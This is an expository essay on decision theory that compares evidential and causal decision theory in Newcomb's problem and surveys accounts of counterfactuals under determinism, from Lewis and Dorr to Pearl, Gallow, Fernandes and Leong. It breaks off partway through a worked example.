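# Choosing an act or choosing a policy in a deterministic world

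## Newcomb's problem, determinism, acts and policies

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and values. The usual method is for the agent to list the acts open to her, estimate how well things would go under each, and take the best. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature already settle which one of these acts she will perform. To compare it with the others, she still has to estimate how well things would go if she performed acts that she never will. Decision theorists disagree about how to do this, most sharply in cases where someone has predicted the choice, because the prediction is a fact about the past that always or nearly always matches an act still to come.

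They also disagree about what she should choose. On one view, she should choose the act that is best now, given everything she has observed. On another, she should choose a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might receive. She should work out which policy was best according to the beliefs she held before observing anything, and then do what that policy assigns to her actual observation.

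Both disagreements involve a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb posed in 1960 and never published. Wolpert and Benford (2010) recall in *What does Newcomb’s paradox teach us?* that Newcomb saw no point in fighting a godlike being and would have taken one box. *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced the puzzle to philosophers, who still disagree about the answer.

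### The two calculations

An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor, which is a being or device that forecasts her choice, has already set the payoffs. If it forecast one-boxing, it put the million in the opaque box; if it forecast two-boxing, it left that box empty. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time. Nozick required only that she be almost certain that the forecast is correct, but a definite figure makes it possible to calculate expected payoffs. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) also uses 99%.

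| | Opaque box full (forecast: one-boxing) | Opaque box empty (forecast: two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Both standard theories tell the agent to maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes an act's expected utility as "a probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes' utilities". If a dollar counts as one unit of utility, both theories use the same utilities for the payoffs and differ only over which probabilities should weight them.

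Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an act should be judged by how good the world is expected to be, given that the act is performed. The weight on each state S of the world is therefore its probability conditional on the act A:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A and S)

If the 99% holds for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, the sums are:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

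So a follower of EDT takes one box, which has a much higher expected payoff under EDT. The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. With these payoffs, the two options have equal expected payoffs at an accuracy of 50.05%, and any higher accuracy favours one box. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, make the same point about everyday life, where employers guess at the trustworthiness of their employees, and spouses at each other's fidelity, rarely perfectly but often much better than chance.

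Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an act should be judged by what it would bring about. David Lewis gave it a standard form in 1981, built on what he called dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a complete statement of which outcome each available act would bring about. The agent may not know which of these hypotheses is true, so she spreads her credence (her degree of belief) over them. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, write Lewis's rule as follows, where C is credence and the last term is the utility of the outcome that act A would bring about if hypothesis K were true:

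U(A) = Σ C(K) · u(outcome of A under K)

The act does not appear inside the credence term. Whatever the agent is considering doing, each hypothesis keeps the weight she already gives it. In Newcomb's problem two hypotheses matter. Either the box is full, so that one-boxing would bring $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, or it is empty, so that they would bring $0 and $1,000. Let p be her credence that the box is full:

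- one box: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

For every value of p, CDT assigns two-boxing an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes whether she is unsure what is in the opaque box or quite sure that it is empty.

When a chooser is almost certain what she will do, EDT and CDT give that act about the same value and disagree only about the value of the other act. Suppose she is almost certain that she will two-box, and therefore sets p at about 0.01. Two-boxing is then worth about $11,000 under both formulas, but one-boxing is worth $990,000 under EDT and $10,000 under CDT. If she is instead almost certain that she will one-box, one-boxing is worth about $990,000 under both, but two-boxing is worth $11,000 under EDT and $991,000 under CDT.

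CDT would have little appeal if Newcomb's problem were the only test. Everitt, Leike and Hutter also describe a world in which a parasite causes unpleasant symptoms and, separately, an attraction to cats. Someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and has no effect on whether she carries the parasite, but people who pet kittens are more often carriers. EDT's formula implies that she shouldn't pet the kitten, because doing so would be evidence that she is a carrier. CDT's formula implies that she should, which seems like the sane answer. Some evidentialists reply that an agent who takes account of the urge she already feels learns nothing more from acting on it, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this repair also leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. In a 2009 survey cited by Everitt and colleagues, 31.4% of the 931 philosophers who responded favoured two boxes, 21.3%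 favoured one, and the rest favoured neither.

### Determinism and the student's exam

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards, including what people choose. It does not imply fatalism, the thesis that what happens will happen whatever anyone does, though the two are easy to confuse. The example of a student before an exam shows the difference.

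Suppose a student values passing an exam at 100 and the effort of studying at −10, and his chance of passing is 90% if he studies and 20% if he does not. He reasons that the world is deterministic, so the result of the exam is already fixed. If he is going to pass, studying leaves him with 90 instead of 100. If he is going to fail, studying leaves him with −10 instead of 0. Studying wastes effort either way, so he concludes that he should go to the beach.

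The premise that the result is already settled is true if determinism is true. But the same past and laws also settle whether he studies, and they settle the result partly through that. He assumes that the result is settled independently of whether he studies, and determinism doesn't justify that assumption.

Dependency hypotheses show the mistake. Given the figures above, and assuming that studying never causes anyone to fail, the student should give 20% credence to "I would pass either way", 10% to "I would fail either way", and 70% to "I would pass if I studied and fail if I didn't". Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 10 = 80, and going to the beach has 0.2 × 100 = 20. Fatalism amounts to ruling out the 70% hypothesis before calculating. A determinist has no reason to rule it out. She believes that exactly one of the three hypotheses is true and that the student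 will do exactly one thing, and both beliefs are compatible with his passing because he studied. Many decision theorists take this approach. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* assumes outright that facts about the future are as fixed as facts about the past, and then asks how an agent should choose.

The student's argument nevertheless has the same form as the argument for two-boxing. In both, someone divides the possibilities in two, finds that one act does better in each half, and concludes that it does better overall. Many philosophers think this reasoning is sound for the boxes, though it is a blunder in the exam. A follower of CDT explains the difference by saying that studying affects whether the student passes, while taking a box has no effect on what is in it. A follower of EDT says that both arguments overlook a conditional probability, since passing is more probable given that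 the student studies, and a full box is more probable given that the two-boxer leaves the $1,000 behind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry considers both diagnoses in turn. It finds conditional probabilities sufficient to show that the student should study, and abandons them only because one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. For example, when a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but the first toss doesn't influence the second.

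Everyone rejects the student's argument, but rejecting it does not resolve Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers think the choice makes a $1,000 difference, so it would be unfair to call them fatalists.

Determinism and prediction are also separate matters. A deterministic world need not contain anyone able to work out what an agent will do, and a predictor could be right 99% of the time in a world with some chance in it. Determinism matters here because it makes a perfect predictor possible. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that if the agent is deterministic and the predictor has a perfect model of her, the model and the agent will always produce the same act. With a 99% predictor, an agent who takes both boxes finds the million one time in a hundred. With a perfect predictor this never happens, so any calculation that includes the $1,001,000 outcome includes a case that the set-up excludes. The philosopher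 Howard Sobel held that this changes nothing and that a one-boxer would still have done better by taking both boxes. Whether that claim makes sense depends on which hypothetical cases one is allowed to consider.

### How much is chosen at once

People often conflate two largely unrelated distinctions when they describe the dispute over Newcomb's problem as one between choosing acts and choosing policies.

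One is whether the agent evaluates a single act, performed now, or a policy, which maps observations to acts. Suppose someone will hear a forecast of rain or of sun and can then carry an umbrella or leave it. She has two acts available after either forecast, but four policies: always carry it, never carry it, carry it only if the forecast is rain, or carry it only if the forecast is sun. In general, m acts and n possible observations give m to the power n policies. In act-level choice, she waits for the forecast and then picks the best act given what she heard. In policy-level choice, she ranks the four policies by the beliefs she held before the forecast, then performs the act that the top-ranked policy assigns to the forecast she hears. Both procedures lead to the same behaviour here because the weather does not depend on her policy.

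The word "policy" also has a narrower use that can mislead. Everitt and colleagues study agents who act repeatedly, and they too define a policy as a function from the history so far to the next act. They find that EDT has two versions in this setting. One treats only the next act as evidence about the world, and the other treats the agent's whole remaining plan as evidence. CDT has only one version, and the two versions of EDT coincide when only one decision remains. But even the agent who treats her whole remaining plan as evidence has already updated on everything she has observed. Policy-level choice in the sense above goes further, since the agent ranks policies as if she had not yet observed anything. The later versions of updateless decision theory (UDT), a family of theories that evaluate choices from the agent's prior beliefs, work this way.

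In Newcomb's problem as stated, every agent sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and a closed box. Because there is only one possible observation, there are only two policies, "take one box" and "take both", and each is equivalent to an act. The agent's ranking of them is the same before and after she looks, since she learns nothing from what she sees. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 if she holds the closed box's contents fixed when she compares policies, but taking one is better by $979,000 if she lets the contents vary with the policy. Advising her to choose the best policy instead of the best act doesn't tell her which comparison to make.

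### What varies with the choice

The other distinction concerns what else changes when the agent imagines choosing differently. In a point counterfactual, she changes only the act and keeps the past, the forecast and her way of deciding fixed. In a timeless counterfactual, she imagines being the kind of agent who would perform the other act, and changes everything that reflects this, including the forecast. A two-boxer who asks "what if I took one box?" imagines leaving with an empty box if she uses a point counterfactual, but if she uses a timeless one, she imagines being a one-boxer, whose box is very probably full.

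Elga, in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, presents EDT and the main forms of CDT as the same rule with different ways of supposing that an act is performed. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when a follower of CDT supposes that she performs an act, she changes the act and its effects and holds everything else fixed. They want her to change the output of her decision procedure instead, along with everything that depends on that output, such as an accurate forecast of it. Their view, functional decision theory (FDT), is that an agent should choose as if setting the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or modelled. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks why they do not use the simpler supposition "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This supposition is not impossible, since some possible agents do choose A.

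Wolpert and Benford reach a similar conclusion through probability theory. Suppose that the predictor is right with probability α greater than one half, whichever way the agent chooses, and that her choice is statistically independent of the forecast. Independence requires a forecast of one-boxing to be equally probable whether she one-boxes or two-boxes. But the predictor's accuracy implies two different probabilities for that forecast, α if she one-boxes and 1 − α if she two-boxes. Both suppositions can therefore hold only if one of her two choices has probability zero. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the one-boxer and the two-boxer are playing different games, that the puzzle as usually told doesn't specify which, and that this resolves the paradox.

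The proof is correct, but the resolution seems too quick. A causal decision theorist can accept that choice and forecast are correlated exactly as the story says. She denies only that the correlation should guide her, because she cannot affect the forecast, and she can deny this without claiming that the two are statistically independent. Wolpert and Benford locate the disagreement in the assumed link between choice and forecast, but which link an agent ought to reason with is still open.

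A follower of EDT lets the forecast vary with her act without considering what kind of agent she is. She also lets everything else correlated with the act vary, which is why she refuses to pet the kitten. Yudkowsky and Soares want the forecast to vary but the parasite (in their version, a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer) to stay fixed, because a predictor models the agent's reasoning and a lesion doesn't. So there are at least two ways to arrive at one-boxing, and neither requires an agent to evaluate anything larger than a single act. Yudkowsky and Soares rank acts throughout their paper, though they mention in a footnote that they would rather rank policies and that it makes no difference for the problems they discuss.

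The two distinctions clearly differ once the agent can observe something that matters. If the second box is also transparent, she may see that it is full or that it is empty, so she has four policies instead of two. An agent who follows EDT takes one box when the second is closed, but takes both when she can see the million. She supposes an act in the same way in both cases, but in the transparent case she also conditions on what she sees, which removes the link between her act and the money.

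An argument about determinism therefore doesn't settle whether an agent should choose acts or policies. If nobody could coherently imagine a deterministic agent acting differently while her past and her way of deciding stayed the same, that would undermine the usual case for two-boxing, which depends on imagining this. It would not show that an agent who has already seen the million should ignore what she sees and follow the policy she would have chosen beforehand. That conclusion needs a separate argument, which would also have to work in an indeterministic world with a good enough predictor. Nor is the success of one-boxers in the standard problem evidence for choosing policies over acts, since there is no difference between the two in that problem.

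## What to hold fixed when imagining a different act

A woman at an auction expects a painting to give her $300 worth of enjoyment. The auctioneer will sell it to her for $500 if she has an arm in the air at noon. At noon she lowers her arm, and the painting goes unsold. If she had raised it, she would have bought the painting and been $200 worse off. That last sentence is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. She needs such claims to decide sensibly. But if the world is deterministic, any complete story in which she raises her arm must also change the past or the laws of nature, and neither seems to be up to her.

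### The past and the laws entail the act

Let H be a complete description of the world up to a thousand years ago, and let L state all the laws. If determinism is true, H and L together entail that she lowers her arm at noon. If she raises it instead, H or L is false. So every possible world (every complete way things might have been) in which her arm goes up either has a different past from ours or breaks one of our laws.

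Neither the past (H) nor the laws of nature (L) seem to be up to an agent. Schwarz's 2014 post *Decision-making under determinism* traces the trouble to the fact that what lies outside a person's control is not closed under logical consequence. She can't affect H or L, but together they entail something she does affect, namely what her arm does. So anyone who imagines her acting differently can't consistently hold fixed everything outside her control.

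Ordinary speech doesn't settle what to give up, because people hold different things fixed on different occasions. Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, imagines two people on a high building with no safety net below. The first says, "If you jumped, you would die." The second replies that he has no death wish, so if he jumped, there would be a net. Both seem right. The first speaker holds the absence of a net fixed. The second holds his own wish to live fixed and infers a different past, which makes his claim a backtracking counterfactual. Gallow calls the first claim a causal counterfactual, meaning one that holds fixed whatever the act does not causally influence. CDT needs causal counterfactuals, and the three recipes that follow are attempts to supply them when the past and the laws cannot both be held fixed.

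### A local miracle

David Lewis proposed the best-known method in his 1979 paper "Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow". It keeps the actual history of the world up to a moment shortly before noon, then adds a small event that the actual laws forbid, called a local miracle. A few extra neurons firing would be enough. After that, events follow the actual laws. Her arm goes up, the auctioneer sells her the painting, and she is $200 worse off. Everything before the miracle stays as it was, including her bank balance and any forecast somebody made about her that morning.

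Lewis reached this recipe by ranking possible worlds by their similarity to ours, but he needed an unusual standard of similarity. *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, a 1984 paper by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, discusses the example that shows why. Most people would agree that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a war. Yet a world with a nuclear war is very unlike ours, and a world in which he presses the button and a tiny fault stops the signal is much more like it. Lewis answered that it matters most to avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature, then to maximise the region of space and time that matches ours exactly, and then to avoid even small violations. He gave approximate resemblance little or no weight.

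These priorities select the right world for the auction, the one with a single small miracle just before noon. A second small miracle could make the auctioneer overlook her arm, leaving the painting unsold. That afternoon would resemble the actual one but not match it exactly, because people would still have seen her arm go up, so the second miracle would achieve nothing that counts under these priorities. Erasing every trace of the raised arm would restore an exact match, but it would take an enormous miracle. A world with no miracle at all would differ from ours throughout its past.

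The recipe has a timing problem. If the miracle comes at the last instant, her arm jerks upward like a puppet's. If it comes earlier, some of the recent past has to change too. Gallow illustrates this with a puzzle he learned from the philosopher Ned Hall. An inattentive colleague would not have noticed if Hall had worn a pink shirt today, but would certainly notice if a miracle turned his shirt pink mid-conversation. Lewis accepted that a short stretch of the past before the act would differ, so even his counterfactuals backtrack a little. Critics have also argued that, for many ordinary irreversible processes, his priorities don't yield the result that the future depends on the present but the past does not.

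A more basic complaint is that, on this recipe, our laws would have been false if she had raised her arm. Gallow remarks that a decision not to read his paper would then have had profound implications for fundamental physics. It may also look as though Lewis thinks people have the power to break laws of nature, which Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument assumes nobody has. Roughly, the argument is that in a deterministic world the distant past and the laws entail everything we do, and nobody has any choice about either, so nobody is ever able to do otherwise.

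Lewis replied in "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981), and Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle (2020), in *Nihil Obstat*, restate his answer with a judge who could have raised her hand. The same answer applies to the woman at the auction. Lewis accepts that she was able to do something such that, if she had done it, an event would have broken a law. But that event would have been the stray firing in her brain, which comes before her arm moves. It would not have been an act of hers, and no act of hers would have caused it. She could have acted otherwise without being able to break a law herself, which would require an act that is itself a violation, such as moving her arm faster than light.

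The distinction is a good one, and it answers the charge that Lewis makes everyone a miracle-worker. But it leaves the odd counterfactual in place: if she had raised her arm, our laws would still have been false, even though she would not have broken them. Beebee and colleagues also point out that in 1981 Lewis assumed that people in a deterministic world are sometimes able to do otherwise, without explaining what this ability consists in. He explained it in an outline he wrote in 2000. Someone is able to do something if there is no obstacle to her doing it, where an obstacle is a cause of failure that would still be there if things were slightly different. A rope around her wrist would be an obstacle, but the precise state of her neurons presumably would not, since a slightly different state would have let the arm go up. In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee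 sides with Lewis against van Inwagen, but she thinks Lewis's view of laws leaves him unable to rule out that people can perform miracles after all.

### The same laws and a different past

Someone who finds it absurd that the laws would have been false can instead hold the laws fixed and let the past differ, an option Dorr defends in *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016). The imagined history obeys the actual laws, leads to a raised arm at noon, and otherwise stays as close as possible to what happened. It differs from ours at every earlier time, but Dorr argues that in typical cases the difference is very slight until shortly before the act. For example, a few particles might be in slightly different positions a thousand years ago, with no visible effect until the morning of the auction, when the difference affects her brain enough that she raises her arm.

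In the auction, her arm still goes up and she still loses $200. The history that people normally rely on in such cases also stays the same, because it concerns things like wars and bank balances, not the exact positions of particles.

The drawback is that the initial conditions of the universe would have been different if she had raised her arm. Gallow objects that this seems false because she has no causal influence over the beginning of the universe. He considers retreating to the weaker claim that the initial conditions *might* have been different, but finds that it seems false for the same reason. A defender of the recipe could borrow Lewis's distinction and say that although the past would have been different, she would not have made it different. As with the laws, this seems to remove the unwanted power but leave the unwanted counterfactual.

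When a predictor is involved, whether the forecast can be held fixed depends largely on how it was made. Suppose someone forecast on Monday whether she would bid, using only her general habits. A lawful history in which she bids could then differ invisibly from ours on Monday and contain the same forecast. But suppose the predictor used a device that read her brain so thoroughly that, as long as it works, the laws guarantee a correct forecast. No lawful history then combines a working device and Monday's actual forecast, that she would not bid, with her bidding. To imagine her bidding, one has to change the forecast or break the device, and either change is visible well before noon. Someone who rules out miracles therefore doesn't have to let the forecast vary with the act unless the link between them is strong enough.

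### Cutting the arrows into the act

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a method that uses a causal graph rather than a description of a whole world, so it avoids choosing between a different past and different laws. In the graph, arrows point to each variable from its parents, the variables that directly influence it. Each variable also has a rule that gives its probabilities for each combination of its parents' values.

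*Decision theory*, a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the procedure. One starts with the graph and its usual probabilities, sets the variable of interest to the imagined value regardless of its parents, leaves every other rule unchanged, and recomputes the probabilities of the outcomes. In the post's example, the season influences whether it is sunny, and sunshine and the day of the week influence how many people go to the beach. To find out whether more people would have gone last Wednesday if it had been sunny, one sets the weather to "sunny", keeps the day at Wednesday, ignores the season, and recomputes attendance.

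In the auction, her tastes influence a state of her brain, which influences her arm, which influences the auctioneer. An intervention sets the arm to "up" and deletes the arrow from her brain to her arm. The auctioneer responds as he normally would, and she loses $200. Because her tastes, her brain and the more distant past stay as they were, this method comes closer than any other to a pure point counterfactual.

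But somebody has to decide which variable to set, and the LessWrong post shows how much this matters in Newcomb's problem. If the agent sets her act, the forecast keeps the same probabilities whatever she does, because no arrow runs from the act to the forecast, so she takes both boxes. She takes one box if she instead sets her "innards", meaning the physical circuitry between her senses and her movements, because the predictor scanned that circuitry and an arrow runs from it to the forecast. The post also considers setting the output of the agent's computation, which makes most sense for agents that are programs. Pearl's procedure works equally well for all three variables, so it can't determine which one she should set.

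Schwarz raises a different objection in *Decision-making under determinism*. He considers the idea that the laws themselves might specify the results of interventions. It could then be true both that she will lower her arm and that she would buy the painting if an intervention replaced the lowering with a raising. He finds this somewhat attractive, but asks whether the laws would still be true, the past would be unchanged and her arm would be up. If all three hold, the imagined outcome is contradictory, and it is unclear how anyone could assign a value to it. If the method doesn't settle these questions, the outcome is incomplete. A causal graph for the auction is incomplete in this way because it has no variable for the laws or for the state of the world a thousand years ago. This is harmless for most decisions, but it matters when something she cares about depends on one of the missing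 facts, as it would if she were betting on the past or the laws.

### Gallow's puzzle

Gallow tries to answer Schwarz's kind of question without accepting either miracles or backtracking. He begins with four claims, adapted from Dorr, that all seem true of someone who makes a choice in a deterministic world. For the auction they are:

1. If she had raised her arm, there would have been no miracle.
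2. If she had raised her arm, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
3. If she had raised her arm, something that is actually true would have been false.
4. If two things would each have been true had she raised her arm, and together they entail another, then that other thing would have been true as well.

These claims can't all be true. By claims 1 and 2, if she had raised her arm, there would have been no miracle and the initial conditions would have been the same. Under determinism, these together entail every actual truth. So by claim 4, every actual truth would still have been true, including that the painting went unsold. This contradicts claim 3, assuming that no possible supposition leads to both a statement and its denial.

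Lewis gives up claim 1, and Dorr gives up claim 2. Hardly anyone wants to give up claim 3, because then nothing would depend on what she did. Every act would have the same expected utility, and the many scientific explanations that appeal to what would have happened otherwise would fail. Standard theories of counterfactuals imply claim 4, so anyone who accepts them has to reject one of the other claims. Gallow rejects claim 4 instead.

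He builds on interventions, and counts a counterfactual as true if it comes out true when one intervenes on a *correct* causal model. Much of his paper is about what makes a model correct. Its variables must be distinct, so that every combination of their values is possible. Its equations must continue to hold in nearby possible worlds as one varies the causes. Finally, it must include every influence between its variables.

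Consider a model with one variable for her arm and another for whether there is a miracle. If the arm has no influence on miracles, then setting it to "up" leaves the miracle variable at "no", and claim 1 is true. On Lewis's way of imagining alternatives, raising her arm would take a miracle, but Gallow argues that the arm still has no influence, because lowering it can take a miracle too. She could have lowered it a little faster or a little later than she actually did, and on Lewis's picture each of these nearby alternatives would take a miracle. So some nearby worlds in which she lowers her arm contain a miracle, while the actual world, in which she also lowers it, does not. The position of her arm therefore doesn't determine whether there is a miracle. On Dorr's way of imagining alternatives, none of the relevant worlds contains a miracle, so the arm again has no influence on miracles.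 The same reasoning with the past and the laws exchanged shows that her arm doesn't influence the initial conditions, so claim 2 is also true.

This argument depends on treating more than one world as nearby when she does what she actually did. Gallow has an independent reason to do this. If only the actual world counted, the birth of Jesus would be directly sufficient for the Defenestration of Prague in 1618, because both happened in that world. He thinks the birth obviously was not, since small differences in it could easily have led to a history with no Catholic Church to quarrel over.

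Claim 4 fails because no correct model can contain the arm, the miracle and the initial conditions together. If there is no miracle and the initial conditions are the actual ones, her arm has to go down, so the three variables are not distinct. When the laws and the initial conditions are considered separately, Gallow's account implies that each would have been the same if she had raised her arm. But it gives no verdict on whether, if she had raised her arm, either there would have been a miracle or the initial conditions would have been different.

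That is hard to accept, because this is the one thing about the imagined case that logic appears to guarantee, since every possible world in which her arm goes up fits the description. Gallow concedes that a sentence like this seems undeniable in ordinary English, but replies that it is not a causal counterfactual and so is no evidence about what she controls. He also attacks a related principle, that if two facts are each outside someone's control then so is their conjunction. Suppose she has a coin that she could flip but doesn't. She can't make it land heads or make it land tails, but she controls whether it lands neither, because she can flip it. The example refutes the principle about control, which the Consequence Argument needs. It does not refute claim 4, because nobody thinks that if she had flipped the coin it would have failed to land heads *and* would have failed to land tails.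 The case against claim 4 therefore rests on the causal models and on how unattractive it is to give up any of the other claims.

### What made her do it

Even with a fully satisfactory answer about the laws and the past, it would still be unclear why she raises her arm in the imagined case. In *Why would you do that?* (2019), Schwarz, a defender of CDT who thinks two-boxing is clearly right, worries about how to state the theory exactly. When someone has every reason to choose one act, we can imagine her choosing another because of a glitch in her brain or because she has different beliefs and desires. These two ways of imagining her choice lead to different evaluations, and both can be wrong.

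In the auction, she lowers her arm because the painting costs $500 and is worth only $300 to her. Suppose a glitch raises her arm instead. She would be horrified, tell the auctioneer it was a mistake, and perhaps see a doctor. That is a different outcome from the $200 loss she had in mind. Now suppose instead that her tastes are different and she would get $900 worth of enjoyment from the painting. Then buying it would leave her $400 better off. If she evaluated bidding this way, she would conclude that she ought to bid for a painting she doesn't much like, on the grounds that she would have liked it more if she had bid.

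Schwarz's own examples have the same structure. Someone afraid of heights sensibly stays away from a cliff edge. If going to the edge would have meant not being afraid, a theory that compares the two cases may wrongly recommend going. Professor Procrastinate declines to write a review because he knows that if he agrees, he will never finish it. If we imagine him accepting for good reasons, we may have to imagine a more diligent professor, and it looks as though he should accept. More generally, if every imagined act fits the motives behind it, an agent would maximise expected utility whatever she did, and would never be able to choose badly. Assigning some probability to the glitch and some to the change of motives only combines the difficulties of both.

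Lewis's miracle and Dorr's altered past leave open whether her desires stay the same, because the small difference could be in the nerves of her arm or in the part of her brain that determines what she likes. An intervention on her arm keeps her desires as they were, but that makes it very close to a glitch.

Gallow replied in the comments that when we imagine a different act, we normally presuppose that the agent's beliefs and desires don't suddenly change, that she acts for some reason even if it is not the best one, and that she keeps acting for that reason until she has finished. This works well for the auction, because the bidder likes the painting a little and so has some reason to bid. We can imagine her giving in to that reason and paying too much, which gives the correct loss of $200. Schwarz asked about someone who has no reason at all to go to the cliff edge and strong reasons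 not to, and what she would say if a friend asked her why she was going. Gallow agreed that decision theory makes the problem harder, because it needs some account of which presuppositions are legitimate. Without one, we risk choosing them to fit the verdict.

A point counterfactual has to keep the agent's actual motives, whether or not it includes a glitch. Changing her motives so that the other act makes sense is a step towards a timeless counterfactual.

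### What counterfactuals are for

So far the test for each method has been whether its results sound right. Fernandes (2024), in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, thinks this is a poor test. A method may match our intuitions only because it was built to match them, and the match does not explain why anyone should care about counterfactuals. She proposes to identify a purpose that counterfactuals serve and then ask which method serves it.

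She concentrates on the job of reasoning from evidence. Suppose your friend Clare met you at a café as planned, and you wonder what would have happened if she hadn't turned up. She would probably have texted you to explain why. To reach this conclusion, you imagine some ordinary mishap earlier in the day. You don't imagine her inexplicably swerving past the door at the last moment, though that would also have kept her away.

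Fernandes's method makes this reasoning precise. Go back from the time of the act to the latest moment at which the act and its absence were both reasonably probable, ideally about 50% each. She calls this the branchpoint. If the laws are deterministic, the probabilities depend on the entire history of the world up to the branchpoint described at the scale of everyday objects, and they come from a standard measure over the arrangements of particles that fit this description. Then find the probability of the consequence given that history and the act:

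P(consequence | act and history up to the branchpoint)

If the probability is very high, the counterfactual is roughly true. No laws are broken, and the imagined course of events is never extremely improbable. The exact microscopic past may differ, as it does on Dorr's view. The method also has logical drawbacks. Two things can each be very probable given an act while their conjunction is not, so Gallow's claim 4 fails here too, though for a different reason. Even the inference from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B" can fail, because something very probable may not happen.

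In the auction, it may be almost certain by one minute to noon that she won't pay $500 for a painting worth $300 to her. The method then puts the branchpoint earlier, perhaps when she first saw the painting and could have fallen in love with it. This implies that if she had bid, she would probably have liked the painting much more. A friend who heard that she had bid would be right to infer this, but it doesn't help her decide whether to bid, for the reason Schwarz gives.

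Fernandes accepts that such cases occur. In her example, someone who is very good at swatting flies decides to swat when and only when a fly is in front of him. The fly's presence makes his decision nearly certain before he makes it, so the branchpoint comes before the fly arrived, and if he hadn't decided to swat, there would have been no fly. This is sound evidential reasoning, but he can't get rid of flies by deciding not to swat them. Fernandes concludes that no single kind of counterfactual can serve both for reasoning about evidence and for working out what an agent controls. Working out what an agent controls requires ruling out backtracking, even if the act then comes about by a miracle or a very unlikely sequence of events. Reasoning about evidence requires events to stay lawful and ordinary, even if the past has to be different. In her view, Lewis got into difficulty by using one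 relation for both purposes.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, the contents of the opaque box already make the agent's choice nearly certain, so the branchpoint should fall before the forecast. With the branchpoint there, if she took only the opaque box, the probability that it contained the million would be 99%, the same probability that EDT uses. But by Fernandes's own argument, this does not show that the agent controls the box's contents.

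Fernandes prefers a separate account of control, on which an agent controls an outcome if her decision can raise its probability in the course of reasonable deliberation. She argues that nobody can control the past in this sense, because a deliberating agent already knows her own beliefs and desires, and given these, her decision gives her no further evidence about earlier events. This seems right for the fly-swatter, who can notice his own urge to swat, but less clearly right for someone facing a predictor who knows her better than she knows herself. Her decision might still be evidence about the forecast after she has considered everything she can learn by introspection. Fernandes would then need some other reason to deny that the agent controls the forecast.

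## Whether a point counterfactual can be coherent

Suppose an agent is going to pull the left of two levers and asks what would happen if she pulled the right one instead. In a point counterfactual, her past and her way of deciding stay the same and only the pull changes. Chris Leong, who writes about decision theory on LessWrong, argues that nobody could ever be in such a situation. If he is right, the usual argument for two-boxing compares the agent's actual act with something impossible.

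### Two levers that do nothing

Leong's example, the Prediction Problem, is a simplified Newcomb's problem. An AI called Alpha scans the agent and predicts which of two levers she will pull. She then pulls one, but neither lever does anything. Alpha pays her $1,000,000 if it predicted left and $1,000 if it predicted right. A thousand people have already played, and Alpha was right about all of them.

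Under EDT, she should pull left, because doing so is excellent evidence that Alpha predicted it. Under CDT, she has no reason to prefer either lever, because both have an expected payoff of p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, where p is her credence that Alpha predicted left. Leong thought that she plainly ought to pull left, and that anyone who could explain why would also have justified one-boxing.

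Leong no longer endorses the Prediction Problem as showing which decision theory is better. He keeps it only to illustrate why people should care about their uncertainty over decision theories. That seems the right use for it. CDT never requires the agent to pull right, so she can pull left without violating it. If she gives 99% credence to CDT and 1% to EDT, she has a reason to pull left and no reason to pull right. In Newcomb's problem, the same agent would have to weigh EDT's recommendation against the extra $1,000 that CDT recommends taking. Her choice of lever is therefore a poor guide to what she should do with the boxes.

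His argument about point counterfactuals doesn't depend on what she should do with the levers, and it needs a separate assessment.

### One brain, one act

In Leong's description, the agent in a point counterfactual "magically" decides differently at the last moment, while a timeless counterfactual replaces her with an agent whose faculties lead to the other act. Leong assumes that the agent is deterministic, because a predictor like Alpha could work out people's choices from a scan only if those choices followed from their earlier states. If her brain leads her to pull left, she would need a different brain to pull right. A point counterfactual keeps the same brain and changes the act without any cause, so Leong concludes that it doesn't correspond to anything real.

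Yet people reason successfully with point counterfactuals all the time. Leong's explanation is that point counterfactuals usually agree with timeless ones. Someone choosing between tea and coffee can imagine her hand reaching for the coffee by magic, or she can imagine being a person who would have ordered coffee. The price and the taste are the same either way. He thinks this agreement is the only reason to care about point counterfactuals, and that an agent should therefore use timeless ones when the two disagree.

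They come apart in a noisy version of the Prediction Problem. Alpha always identifies people who will pull left, but identifies those who will pull right only 90% of the time. Evaluated timelessly, the levers are worth:

- left: 1 × $1,000,000 = $1,000,000
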